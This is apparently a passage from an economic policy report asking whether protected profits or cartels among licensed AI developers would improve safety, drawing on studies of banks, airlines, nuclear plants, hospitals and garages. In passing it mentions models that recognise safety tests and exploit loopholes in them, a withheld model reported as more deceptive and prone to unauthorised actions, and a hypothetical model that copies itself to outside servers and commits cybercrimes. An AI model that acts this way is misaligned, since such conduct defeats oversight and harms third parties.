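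American deposit insurance worked well for most of its first 50 years but ran into serious trouble in the early 1980s. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, Keeley (1990) attributed the trouble to competition. He argued that competition reduced the value of bank charters, so banks had less to lose and chose riskier assets and held less capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. The 1988 working-paper version tested this on 85 large bank holding companies, using data from 1970 to 1986.

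The same reasoning applies to an AI licensee that is tempted to skip a safety measure. Suppose that skipping it earns the company $1 billion nine times out of ten, and that the tenth time a failure costs it a licence worth *V*:

- Expected gain: 0.9 × $1 billion = $900 million
- Expected loss: 0.1 × *V*

The gamble loses money on average once *V* exceeds $9 billion. A company with a $5 billion licence would expect to gain $400 million by gambling, while one with a $20 billion licence would expect to lose $1.1 billion. If collusion raised the licence's value from $5 billion to $20 billion, a company that would have gambled would choose to be careful instead.

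The $9 billion threshold would stay the same even if the failure also did $200 billion of damage to the public, as long as the company paid for none of it. The threshold would rise to $36 billion if the regulator revoked the licence after only one failure in four. If the regulator would never revoke a licence, no amount of profit from holding one would deter the gamble. A bank that runs out of money can't carry on as before, whatever officials decide, but an AI company could do great harm to the public and remain profitable unless somebody decided to punish it.

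The larger the possible gain from a gamble, the more valuable a licence must be to deter it. A gamble that could win $10 billion is worth taking if the licence is worth less than $90 billion, and the next big advance in AI may bring a far larger gain. In Gan's model, larger profits alone also don't make a racing developer more patient.

A company also can't lose more than it owns. Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it couldn't pay for the harm it might cause, and such a company has too little reason to be careful. Protected profits would give it more to lose, but compulsory insurance could do so without raising prices to customers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains that premiums based on risk make a company pay for a possible disaster in advance, a little each year. If the insurer can see how careful the company is, extra care lowers the premium. Trout,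 who works for an AI insurance company, cites evidence from environmental accidents that companies take less care when they couldn't pay the damages, and that compulsory insurance can help.

### Banks that faced new rivals

For most of the twentieth century, American states kept out banks from other states. They began to let them in during the 1980s, each choosing when and from which states. In *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?*, Jiang, Levine and Lin (2017) used these dates and each bank's distance from the newly admitted states to estimate how much new competition it faced. When California opened its market to Arizona banks, for example, banks in southern California could expect more new competition than banks in the north. The researchers could therefore compare banks within the same state and year, which rules out many other explanations for differences in risk.

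A study of 446 bank holding companies between 1987 and 1995 found that when a bank went from the 25th to the 75th percentile of competition, its share price volatility and the expected loss on its worst trading days each rose by about 50%. Profits and charter values fell, and banks moved into less traditional business and lent more often to new customers. These results fit Keeley's account and are the best evidence that protected profits restrain risk-taking.

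Share prices measure danger to shareholders, however, and studies using other measures of bank risk have found different results. Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier study that found fewer bad loans after the same deregulation. They also cite an international comparison in which countries with higher barriers to new banks were more likely to suffer banking crises, although cause is hard to establish in such comparisons. One possible reason is that protected banks charge higher interest, which puts off careful borrowers and pushes the others towards riskier projects. *Bank Competition and Financial Stability* describes a theory in which more competition first makes banks less likely to fail, then, beyond some point, more likely.

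The restraining effect of a valuable charter has also changed over time. *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking* (Furlong and Kwan, 2005) examined American banks from 1986 to 2003 and found a strong effect in the earlier years but a weaker one later, although the average charter had become much more valuable. By then banks held more capital, and supervisors and lenders were punishing risk more directly. That suggests protected profits improve safety most where supervision is weak. But a weak supervisor is also the least likely to revoke an AI company's licence, so licensees under one may have little fear of losing those profits.

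### Airlines before and after deregulation

Until 1978, American airlines were much like a closed group of licensees. A federal board controlled their fares and decided who could fly which routes, while a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, regulated safety. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) studied 35 large airlines from 1957 to 1986 to test whether they had more accidents after less profitable years.

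Rose found that when an airline's operating margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, its expected accident rate the next year was 7.4% lower. At the rates of the early 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The estimate is imprecise because accidents are rare. But the effect was larger and clearer when she compared each airline only with its own average, so the explanation can't simply be that good managers are good at both profits and safety.

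The effect came mainly from the smaller airlines. Among them, one extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4–8% fewer reported incidents (hazards that fell short of an accident). For the largest airlines, profits had no clear effect on accidents, and more profitable years were followed by more incident reports. Rose suggests that the safety agency may have watched the largest airlines more closely, leaving them less freedom to economise on safety. As in the later bank data, profits seem to matter less where supervision is strict.

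After 1978, airlines lost their protected fares but remained subject to safety regulation. Rose found no increase in accident risk over this period, once the analysis allowed for the airlines' finances and operating conditions. This weakens the case for protecting AI companies' profits for the sake of safety.

Later research complicates the link between profits and safety. Peter Madsen studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they were safest when they were doing much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*. An accident was 7% less likely for every 10% that an airline's results were above or below its profit goal. Accidents were therefore most likely at airlines close to their goal, perhaps because a small saving could decide whether they reached it.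 If AI managers raised their profit targets whenever prices went up, a cartel would leave them just as tempted to cut spending on safety.

### Nuclear plants that had to sell their power

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, American utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent companies. The utilities had charged regulated prices that covered their costs, while the new owners had to sell electricity in competitive markets. Some policymakers feared the new owners would neglect safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the sold reactors with those the utilities kept, before and after the sales.

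The reactors that changed hands produced considerably more electricity and had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. But *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, a replication by Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai, corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods and found much smaller effects on emergency shutdowns. Without 2008 and 2009, the effects were no longer statistically significant. Hausman responded in *Comment* (2019). The evidence that competition made the plants safer is therefore fragile, but neither side found that it made them more dangerous.

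Hausman attributes the improvement to what an owner loses when a reactor shuts down. A reactor is cheap to run once built, so each day of operation in a competitive market was very profitable. If a safety problem closed the plant, the owner lost those profits and also had to pay for repairs. A utility that could pass its costs on to customers lost less.

This is Keeley's argument again, except that here competition goes with more care. The new owners had large profits at stake, and a strict regulator could stop them from earning any. On this account, the utilities were less careful because their income depended too little on their performance. Licensed AI developers with guaranteed customers could be in the same position as the utilities if they kept getting paid whatever went wrong. They would be closer to the new owners if a regulator could order them to switch off an unsafe model and refund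 their subscribers.

Hausman warns that the result might not hold under weaker safety rules, and that the owner of a plant about to close may skip repairs because it has no future profits to protect. No one can measure the risk of a meltdown directly, so the study assumes that plants with fewer small failures are less likely to have a catastrophic one. The same assumption would be necessary for AI.

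### Hospitals and garages

English hospitals and American garages show how competition can improve safety or undermine it even when companies can't compete on price.

In 2006 the English government gave patients a choice of hospital and published information about quality. It also fixed the prices of treatment, which hospitals had previously negotiated with the public bodies that paid them. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2010) used records from 162 hospitals to compare areas where patients had several hospitals within reach with areas where they had few. After the reform, patients in the more competitive areas were less likely to die and went home sooner, and their treatment cost no more. Because prices were fixed, a hospital could attract patients only by offering something better than its rivals.

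Garages that test vehicle emissions compete for drivers who want their cars to pass. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State, which limited what garages could charge. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more vehicles and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. Passing a dirty car harmed people who were not the garage's customers. The results show an association, and some garages may differ in the cars they attract, but the loss of customers whose cars failed shows how competition puts pressure on garages to pass cars.

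Both cases resemble a price agreement that leaves customers free to switch. Firms still compete for those customers, which saves lives if customers want safety but endangers other people if they want leniency. But a government set the prices in both cases, so neither the hospitals nor the garages could keep raising them as a cartel would.

### Which of these industries AI resembles

Competition rewards a company for what its buyers can see and want. That goes a long way towards explaining why the industry studies disagree:

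| Industry | Can buyers judge safety? | Do they want it? | Who bears the harm? | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | With difficulty | Insured depositors have little reason to care | Owners, the deposit insurer and the wider economy | More competition went with riskier shares, but perhaps fewer bad loans |
| Airlines | Only roughly | Yes | Passengers, crew and the airline | Lower profits went with more accidents at smaller airlines |
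| Nuclear plants | No | Most care about the price of power | Mainly neighbours; the owner if the plant closes | Competitive markets did not make plants less safe |
| Hospitals | Partly, from published information | Yes | Patients | More competition went with fewer deaths |
| Emissions tests | They can find a lenient garage | No | Everyone who breathes the air | More competition went with more lenient tests |

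Frontier AI fits more than one row because its dangers fall on different people. Trout gives the example of a company whose AI coding agent introduces a bug into another company's main platform, causing widespread shutdowns. The customer bears much of that harm, so it wants to avoid it. If outsiders published reliable comparisons of coding agents, the market could work much as it did for English patients, and licensees that divided up their customers would remove a useful pressure to make agents safer.

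Other customers want less safety. Someone who wants help breaking into a computer will prefer the model that refuses least, and plenty of honest users find refusals annoying. Developers competing for these customers are in the same position as the garages. Collusion could help, because a licensee that wasn't afraid of losing customers could refuse more requests. A common rule on what models must refuse would relieve the same competitive pressure without letting developers overcharge.

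A third example from Trout involves no customers. A model still being tested copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. Buyers can't avoid this danger by choosing another product, so the nuclear plants are the closest comparison. How careful the developer is would depend on its conscience, its liability and what a regulator could take away.

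AI regulators would find safety harder to measure than nuclear inspectors do, who can count emergency shutdowns. Bengio and colleagues reported in February that safety testing before release had become less reliable, because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. If regulators can't tell whether a licensee has been careful or just lucky, they can't make the value of its licence depend on care.

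AI testing could also go wrong in the way the garages did, since they are private inspectors who depend on the people they inspect. Amodei's November principles allow licensed testers to examine models. If each developer could choose and pay its own tester, the testers might compete by passing doubtful models. Karpf feared that developers would corrupt their evaluators, and judging by the New York data, competition between evaluators could make this worse. A regulator could avoid much of the problem by assigning testers to developers.

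### What extra money would buy

More money makes AI safer only if enough of it goes to safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, models developers that divide their spending between performance, which helps them beat their rivals, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. The "safety tax" in the paper's subtitle is the cost of making a system safe. Jensen and colleagues calculated how developers would respond to changes in the price of computing power.

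If the developers are alike, more expensive compute makes AI safer only when performance grows faster than safety as spending rises, because developers who buy less compute then lose more performance than safety. In that case, cheaper compute can make AI more dangerous, even though it also makes safety research cheaper. A large enough subsidy to one developer can make a disaster as unlikely as anyone wants, but subsidizing a developer that is only slightly more careful than its rivals often does harm.

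A cartel would be a poor way to improve safety. It would spread money across all the licensees, whether or not they are careful, instead of giving one a large lead. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, extra resources for everyone make AI safer only if there are few enough companies. Unlike cheaper compute, a cartel's profits would not lower the cost of a unit of safety research.

Large sales also encourage research more than high prices do. Companies pay for much of their safety research before a product goes on sale, and the cost is the same however many people use it. Trout cites theory in which more competition leaves each company with fewer sales over which to recover that cost, so each does less research. A merger could reverse this by giving one company all the sales. A cartel would raise the profit on each sale but reduce the number of sales, so it would have only part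 of the merger's advantage.

### What AI developers do with the money they have

Frontier developers such as OpenAI are far from having profits to spare. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI took in about $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, but made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (The Next Web, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026).

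A typical price cartel would not close that gap. If OpenAI raised its prices by 16%, the average overcharge that Boyer and Kotchoni estimated, and lost no customers, it would take in another $1.6 billion a quarter and still lose more than $9 billion. At Connor's median of 23%, the loss would be $8.6 billion. So in the near term, collusion on price would reduce the money OpenAI needs from investors without giving it a surplus to spend on safety. The motive could still work, because a licence can be valuable for its future profits while its owner is losing money. But those profits depend on still having a leading model when they arrive, which also gives the owner a reason to race.

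Despite these losses, investors have been paying for OpenAI's chips, staff and research, and its managers decide how much of these go to safety. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a new team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, to be used over four years on controlling AI much more intelligent than people. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune in May 2024 that the team never received that share, according to people familiar with its work. OpenAI had by then disbanded the team. The company had enough investors in that period, but its computing power was scarce and other projects got it first. Higher prices would have given OpenAI more money without requiring its managers to keep the promise.

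Developers' safety spending is hard to measure because companies have no agreed way of counting it, and some of it also serves the business. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, and protecting it from theft protects the company's investment as well as the public. Gan's figure of 5% of compute for safety research is an assumption. Rose could test whether airlines had fewer accidents when their finances improved, but nobody can test whether AI developers spend more on safety when theirs do without comparable accounts over several years.

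Ownership may affect spending on safety more than prices do. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the non-profit foundation that controls it received a stake then worth about $130 billion. The foundation promised an initial $25 billion for health research and for making society more resilient to AI. It did not say how much each would get, and the promise does not show what it has spent. Still, an owner with a public purpose can spend its wealth on safety whether or not the company faces competition.

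A licence could also require companies to spend part of their income on safety. This would fund the work more reliably than trusting managers with a cartel's profits. In Gan's model, however, developers respond to required safety effort by racing faster, which cancels part of the benefit.

### A model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI cancelled an important release in the same quarter it lost $10.9 billion. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

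OpenAI's decision counts against the strongest version of the case for collusion, that developers can't put safety first while rivals are close behind. OpenAI had no secure profits and no agreement that Anthropic or Google would wait. Because the decision meant missing a planned date, it is also more convincing than a promise to be careful in future.

The decision is weaker evidence that competition leads to enough caution. Business customers would notice and dislike deception and unauthorised actions, so releasing the model might have cost OpenAI sales. Altman had endorsed a slower pace 16 days earlier, and the attack on Hugging Face had already drawn attention to what OpenAI's agents might do. The sacrifice was also fairly short, because OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI has since said, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), that stricter requirements are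 slowing its releases.

A model that customers loved but that endangered only third parties would be a more revealing case. The company would lose sales by holding it back and might lose nothing by releasing it. Protected profits would make a delay easier to afford, but managers would still need a reason to choose it, such as liability for the harm or a regulator able to detect the danger and willing to revoke the licence.

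## Whether licensees would keep the agreement

A licensee gains most by secretly breaking an agreement that its rivals keep. In a price cartel, it can offer customers a discount while the others charge the agreed price. Under a limit on the pace of development, it can keep training while the others wait. Every member knows the others have this incentive, so an agreement lasts only if a member would lose more than it gained by breaking it.

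### Why a price cartel can hold

The textbook calculation compares the profit from cheating once with the future profits that cheating destroys. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, set it out for companies that sell the same product at the same cost:

1. *N* companies share a profit of *M* in each period, so each earns *M*/*N* for as long as the cartel lasts.
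2. A dollar earned in the next period is worth δ dollars today. This number, the discount factor, is close to 1 for a patient company. Staying in the cartel is therefore worth *M*/*N* × (1 + δ + δ² + …), which equals (*M*/*N*) ÷ (1 − δ).
3. A company that slightly undercuts the others takes all the customers and earns the whole of *M* once. The others then start a price war that never ends, and nobody earns anything afterwards.
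4. Cheating doesn't pay if (*M*/*N*) ÷ (1 − δ) is at least *M*, which means δ ≥ 1 − 1/*N*.

For the agreement to hold, the discount factor must be at least 0.50 with two licensees, 0.67 with three and 0.80 with five. Licensees in a larger group must be more patient because each has a smaller share to lose and more customers to gain by breaking the agreement. The smallest licensee is the most tempted to break it for the same reason, and one with a tenth of the market needs a discount factor of at least 0.90.

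A "period" here is the time the other licensees take to respond to a price cut. Suppose each company values a dollar next year at 90 cents today. Five equal licensees could then sustain a high price if they responded to a cut within about two years (0.9² = 0.81), and three could take nearly four years. AI companies post their subscription prices, so rivals would notice a cut the same day.

Secret discounts to business customers are harder to police because a company that loses sales can't tell whether a rival undercut it or customers wanted less. In the version of the model that covers this case, the cartel has to start a temporary price war whenever sales collapse, even if nobody cheated, because otherwise any company could cheat and blame its rivals' lost sales on weak demand.

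### When cheating wins a lasting lead

The threat of a price war deters cheating because it would put the cheat back on equal terms with its competitors. In a fast-moving industry, companies may not stay on equal terms. Ivaldi and colleagues consider two price-fixing companies that both do research. In each period there is a probability ρ that one of them makes a discovery that drives the other out of the market. Future cartel profits are then worth less, because the cartel may not survive to earn them. The discount factor needed to sustain collusion rises from 0.50 to 1/(2(1 − ρ)), which is 0.67 when ρ is 25%. Once ρ exceeds 50%, no company is patient enough to keep the agreement. By the same reasoning, five companies with equal chances of making the discovery could not collude if ρ exceeded 20%.

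Breaking a pacing agreement is even more tempting, because the cheating itself produces the discovery. The other licensees can resume training when they find out, but they will be behind. In Gan's main scenario with three developers, a secret one-month lead would raise the cheater's chance of winning the prize from 33% to 35%. A one-year lead would raise it to 55%, and the others could not undo that by then racing at the same speed. Licensees could reduce the temptation by detecting breaches sooner or by making the prize smaller, for example by agreeing to share any capability findings a breach produced.

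If faster development makes a catastrophe more likely, a developer that cheats by developing faster also endangers itself. That gives it a reason to keep the agreement that a firm offering a secret discount doesn't have.

### A race against a safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask whether this shared danger could make two profit-seeking companies slow down without a regulator. In their model, each company chooses its speed at every moment, from a complete stop to full speed. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed rate slower than full speed. There is no danger while both companies stay at or below the threshold. Once either company passes it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the risk may grow as the company moves further past it. A disaster ends both companies' profits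 for good. Until then, a company's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

Pacing means advancing exactly as fast as the threshold. How much profit a company loses by pacing depends on what its rival does. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's own work at full speed makes its profit grow at a rate of 100% a year, while its rival's work at full speed makes that profit shrink at a rate of 90% a year. Suppose also that the threshold rises at half of full speed.

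- If both companies race, their profits grow at 10% a year. If both pace, they grow at 5%. Slowing down together therefore costs each of them 5 percentage points of growth.
- If one company paces while the other races, it gives up half of the growth from its own work, or 50 points.

In the paper's notation, these costs are (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, where *g* is the threshold's speed, α is the growth from a company's own work and β is the loss from its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh compare them with the risk of disaster. If the risk is the same whenever AI is ahead of the threshold, and the companies start level with each other and with the threshold, there are three possibilities:

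| Rate of disaster per year while AI is ahead of safety | What survives | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Only racing | Either company gains by racing, even if it is sure that the other would pace |
| 5% to 50% | Racing or pacing | Both prefer pacing together, but neither gains by slowing down against a rival that always races |
| Above 50% | Only pacing | A company gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival always races |

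A promise to slow down would help most when the risk is between 5% and 50%, where each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Below 5%, the companies would break the promise, and above 50% they would hardly need it. These figures refer to the risk the companies believe they face, so an executive who thinks the danger is 2% a year would presumably break an agreement that a more worried rival would keep.

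Faster safety progress makes pacing easier, because a company gives up less speed to stay safe. If the threshold rose at 90% of full speed, the two cut-offs in the example would fall to 1% and 10%. Pacing is also easier for more patient companies if the risk grows as AI gets further ahead.

Pacing is harder to start if AI is already well ahead of the threshold. The companies would have to stop completely and live with the danger while safety caught up, and the leader may prefer to keep racing. If AI advances faster than safety work, as Amodei fears, companies will have less reason to keep an agreement the longer they wait to make one.

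### Progress that rivals cannot see

In the middle range, each company can deter the other from speeding up by threatening to race forever if it does. The threat is credible because racing is the best response to a rival that races. But a company can respond only to what it sees, and developers have stronger models internally than the ones they sell.

Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag between a company developing a capability and deploying it, which is when its rival first sees it. A company that breaks the agreement can race undetected for the whole lag. In the example, a lag of 12 months would give it a lead worth six months of full-speed work. The rival would then race too, but it would never close the gap.

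The more dangerous racing is, the longer the lag that pacing can survive. With the same invented figures and a discount rate of 15% a year, the formula gives a maximum lag of about two and a half months if the risk is 6% a year, almost a year if it is 10%, and two and a half years if it is 20%. Secrecy is therefore most damaging when companies think the danger is barely large enough to justify slowing down.

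Outsiders had some view of internal progress in 2026. As evidence of the gap between public and internal capabilities, Fudenberg and Koh cite a METR report on the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. The report, which METR called a pilot, covered February and March and came out on 19 May, so the public learned of the work between seven weeks and three and a half months later. In the example, a delay that long would be acceptable at a risk of 10% a year, but perhaps not at 6%. Assessing the risks from internal agents is also a different task from checking whether a company has kept to a speed limit.

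Evaluators who work inside the companies, as Amodei proposes, could report much faster. Fudenberg and Koh think such evaluators could shorten or even eliminate the lag. To do so, the evaluators would have to measure capabilities as well as safety practices, and the company would have to let them tell its rivals or a regulator what they found. Anthropic has promised to admit such evaluators, but this gives it little assurance about its rivals unless they do the same.

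Better monitoring can also backfire. In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model, a company that stops can never restart, and each would like to stop second. With faster detection, a company loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. If the companies trust each other only moderately, a small improvement in monitoring can lead both to wait when they would otherwise have stopped immediately. A larger improvement solves the problem. Licensees might also avoid it by agreeing to slow down on the same date.

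### How long cartels have lasted

Real cartels have often held together for years. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed studies of hundreds of cartels and found that they lasted about five years on average, though many collapsed within a year and some lasted for decades. In 19 industries that historians and economists had studied closely, the median was six years, and the De Beers diamond cartel lasted a century before it first broke down. Most of these cartels either left good records or ended up in court, so they may not be typical.

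Five years would be far longer than the extra year or two of safety research that Amodei hopes to gain.

The same review gives reasons to doubt that secret cheating is the main threat. In the 19 industries, cheating ended fewer than 10% of the cartels. Newcomers ended just over a third, disputes over terms about a quarter, war 15%, and legal action a little over 10%. Larger samples are less reassuring, because "cheating and disagreement" was behind 24% to 59% of collapses. But that category combines secret cheating with open quarrels about market shares, which need different remedies.

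Successful cartels worked hard to make cheating difficult. In seven of the 19 industries, members sold through a joint agency, so they could not offer secret discounts. Members of the citric acid cartel of the 1990s compared monthly sales figures, and a member that sold more than its quota had to buy acid the next year from one that had sold less. American sugar refiners took accusations of cheating to their trade association, where the accused refiner could try to prove its innocence.

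*Breaking up is Hard to Do*, a study of international cartels, found that cartels with a plan for compensating members when demand shifted were much less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to break up, and the study concludes that "Cartels that have to punish are not stable cartels." Retaliation may be a symptom of a failing cartel as well as a cause. Still, this is evidence against relying on the endless price war described in textbooks, or on a threat to race, to hold an agreement together.

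The evidence that patience holds cartels together is mixed. *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2015) examined more than 500 American price-fixing cartels and found that they broke up more often when real interest rates were high. The discount-factor condition predicts this, because high rates make future profits worth less. *Breaking up is Hard to Do* found no such effect from market interest rates, but it did find one from individual companies' discount rates. A licensee that is short of cash may therefore be the most likely to break the agreement.

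AI licensees would probably find it harder than most cartels to agree on terms. Citric acid makers could count tonnes, but AI developers would have to decide when a model is "significantly more capable" than the last one, and new training methods could force them to revisit that question every few months. Ivaldi and colleagues similarly point out that under tacit collusion, it may be unclear whether a company that improves its product has broken the understanding.

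Rapid growth makes collusion easier among a fixed number of companies, because they have more future profit to lose. But a British study cited by Levenstein and Suslow found collusion less common in fast-growing industries than in those with moderate growth, perhaps because growth attracts newcomers and makes the future less certain. A closed licence would keep out domestic newcomers but wouldn't remove the uncertainty.

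### What a licence adds

If the government had approved the agreement, licensees could rely on a regulator to enforce it, whereas members of an illegal cartel can't ask a court to punish a member that cheats. The regulator would have audits, reports of computing power and perhaps evaluators inside each company to help it detect violations, and it could threaten to revoke a violator's licence.

Gan's contest for the prize gives a rough idea of how strong this threat must be. Suppose again that each of three licensees has a business worth $100 billion and an equal chance of a $300 billion prize. Together these are worth $200 billion to each licensee, and it would lose everything along with its licence. Ignoring the danger of a catastrophe, the threat would have to be about this strong:

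| Secret lead before detection | Cheat's chance of the prize | Expected gain from cheating | Chance of losing the licence that would deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 35% | $5 billion | 2.5% |
| 6 months | 44% | $32 billion | 14% |
| 12 months | 55% | $65 billion | 25% |

Fast detection partly makes up for a regulator's reluctance to punish. Even a weak threat is enough to deter licensees from breaking the agreement if evaluators find a breach within a month. If detection takes a year, the government must be willing to shut down a leading AI company at least one time in four, and critics have good reason to doubt that it would.

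A milder penalty might be more credible. The citric acid cartel made members give back what they had gained, and a regulator could make developers give back time. A developer that started training three months early would have to wait three months longer before using or selling the model. This would remove most of the lead and leave the company in business, so officials would be less reluctant to impose it. It would work only if the developer hadn't already used the model to build a better one.

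Reports of computing power can also miss progress, because a developer could stay within a limit on compute and still get ahead by finding a more efficient way to train. Someone inside the company might notice this, but an official could not detect it from electricity use. Auditors would therefore need to test the strongest internal models as well as count chips.

### How the same records could police a price cartel

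Members of a price cartel also need to know what the others are doing, and much of what helps a regulator enforce a slower pace could help licensees overcharge. European cardboard makers reported their orders, production, sales and capacity use to Fides, a Swiss company that combined the figures and sent back the totals. Levenstein and Suslow compare four samples of American price-fixing cases, in which trade associations took part in 23% to 44% of the cartels. Levenstein and Suslow also give examples of governments making information easier to share, such as the Federal Trade Commission's promotion of uniform accounting in the 1920s.

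Licensing records could be even more useful to a cartel. If licensees could see how much computing power each used to serve customers, they could estimate one another's sales every month. A company winning business with secret discounts would stand out, even if its posted prices hadn't changed.

More information can weaken a cartel. *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* discusses price-fixing cartels whose members kept their market shares secret from one another, and points out that knowing too much can give a member new ways to cheat. But a regulator could not count on the licensees to share too much information with one another.

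The regulator could instead publish less. Ivaldi and colleagues explain that figures for individual companies help a cartel more than industry totals do, and that even detailed figures help little if they arrive late. To enforce a limit on pace, licensees need to know only whether each company has kept to it. Evaluators could announce that quickly, while the regulator kept sales and computing figures confidential or published them later as industry totals.

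The licensees would then know too little about one another's progress to judge how serious a breach was or how hard to retaliate. They would have to leave punishment to the regulator, and would keep to the slower pace only if they trusted it to act.

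## Whether high prices would draw in developers outside the agreement

A regulator might stop licensees from cheating on their agreement, but developers outside the agreement never accepted its terms. In the 19 industries that Levenstein and Suslow reviewed, entry by new firms ended more than three times as many cartels as cheating did.

An agreement can help outsiders in two ways. High prices let them sell at a profit even if their costs are higher or their models are worse, and they can spend that profit on growing. If the agreement also slows progress at the frontier, outsiders can catch up more easily.

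### How outsiders limit what a cartel can charge

Suppose customers buy 100 − *P* subscriptions at a price of *P* dollars, and each subscription costs the licensees $20 to supply. If nobody else can sell, colluding licensees make the most profit by charging $60. They sell 40 subscriptions and make $1,600.

Now suppose outsiders supply *P* − 40 subscriptions at any price *P* above $40, and none below that. If the licensees keep charging $60, outsiders take 20 of the 40 sales. The licensees can earn more by charging less. Their sales are (100 − *P*) − (*P* − 40), or 140 − 2*P*, and their profit of (*P* − 20)(140 − 2*P*) is highest at $45.

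| | Price | Licensees sell | Outsiders sell | Licensees earn | Outsiders earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outsiders | $60 | 40 | 0 | $1,600 | $0 |
| Outsiders enter, licensees keep their price | $60 | 20 | 20 | $800 | $200 |
| Outsiders enter, licensees choose their best price | $45 | 50 | 5 | $1,250 | $12.50 |
| Licensees price outsiders out | $40 | 60 | 0 | $1,200 | $0 |

The outsiders' earnings are what they make before deducting the cost of developing their models. If the cartel charges $60, outsiders have $200 to spend on better models. If it charges $40, they have nothing to spend, and the cartel earns only $50 less than it could. If the licensees competed, the price would fall to $20 and outsiders couldn't sell.

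The example also works if outsiders have low costs but a worse model. Suppose they can supply the first subscription for $10, but customers will pay $30 less for their model than for the licensees'. They can then sell only when the licensees charge more than $40, as before. If the licensees slow down and the $30 gap shrinks to $10, outsiders can sell whenever the licensees charge more than $20. The licensees' best price falls to $40, outsiders sell 20 subscriptions, and the licensees earn $800, half of what they earned alone. A cartel that also slows development would therefore find it harder to keep its prices high.

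### How close the outsiders are

Many of the strongest outsiders today are Chinese companies that release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared these models with the best models on public sale as of 3 December 2026. The leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days before that date, and 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November.

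Outsiders are further behind in cyberattack skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months in October. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, had put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

| Comparison | Outsiders | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open-weight model, from China | General | 3 months |
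| Raschka, December 2026 | Best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo | General | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Best open-weight model, from China | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Two Chinese open-weight models | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | Best open-weight models | General | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese models | General | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

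These figures probably understate the lead of the American companies, which have stronger models that they haven't released. The figures measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes this from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. An agreement on pace depends on how long the follower will need, which nobody can measure in advance.

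Developers outside the agreement already charge far less. AISI compared Anthropic's Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro on cyber tasks that both always solved, and calculated from advertised prices that Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro $0.28. The gap was smaller between Opus 4.6, at $15.17, and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, at $6.12. Customers who pay 45 times as much presumably need something that the cheaper model can't do, or don't trust it, so few of them would switch because of a typical cartel overcharge of 16% to 23%.

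Other customers do respond to price. One software executive told Axios (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026) that use of open-weight models had surged because the flagship models were "too expensive". In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that the best open-weight models can now do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. They report that Fireworks, which runs such models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, twice the volume OpenAI's developer service had handled in late March.

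But customers who switch to an open-weight model may run it themselves or pay a company such as Fireworks to host it, rather than pay its developer. High prices at the licensees would therefore fund the next open-weight model less directly than the example suggests. On present evidence, slower progress at the frontier would help outsiders more than a moderate price rise would.

### Copying the leaders' models

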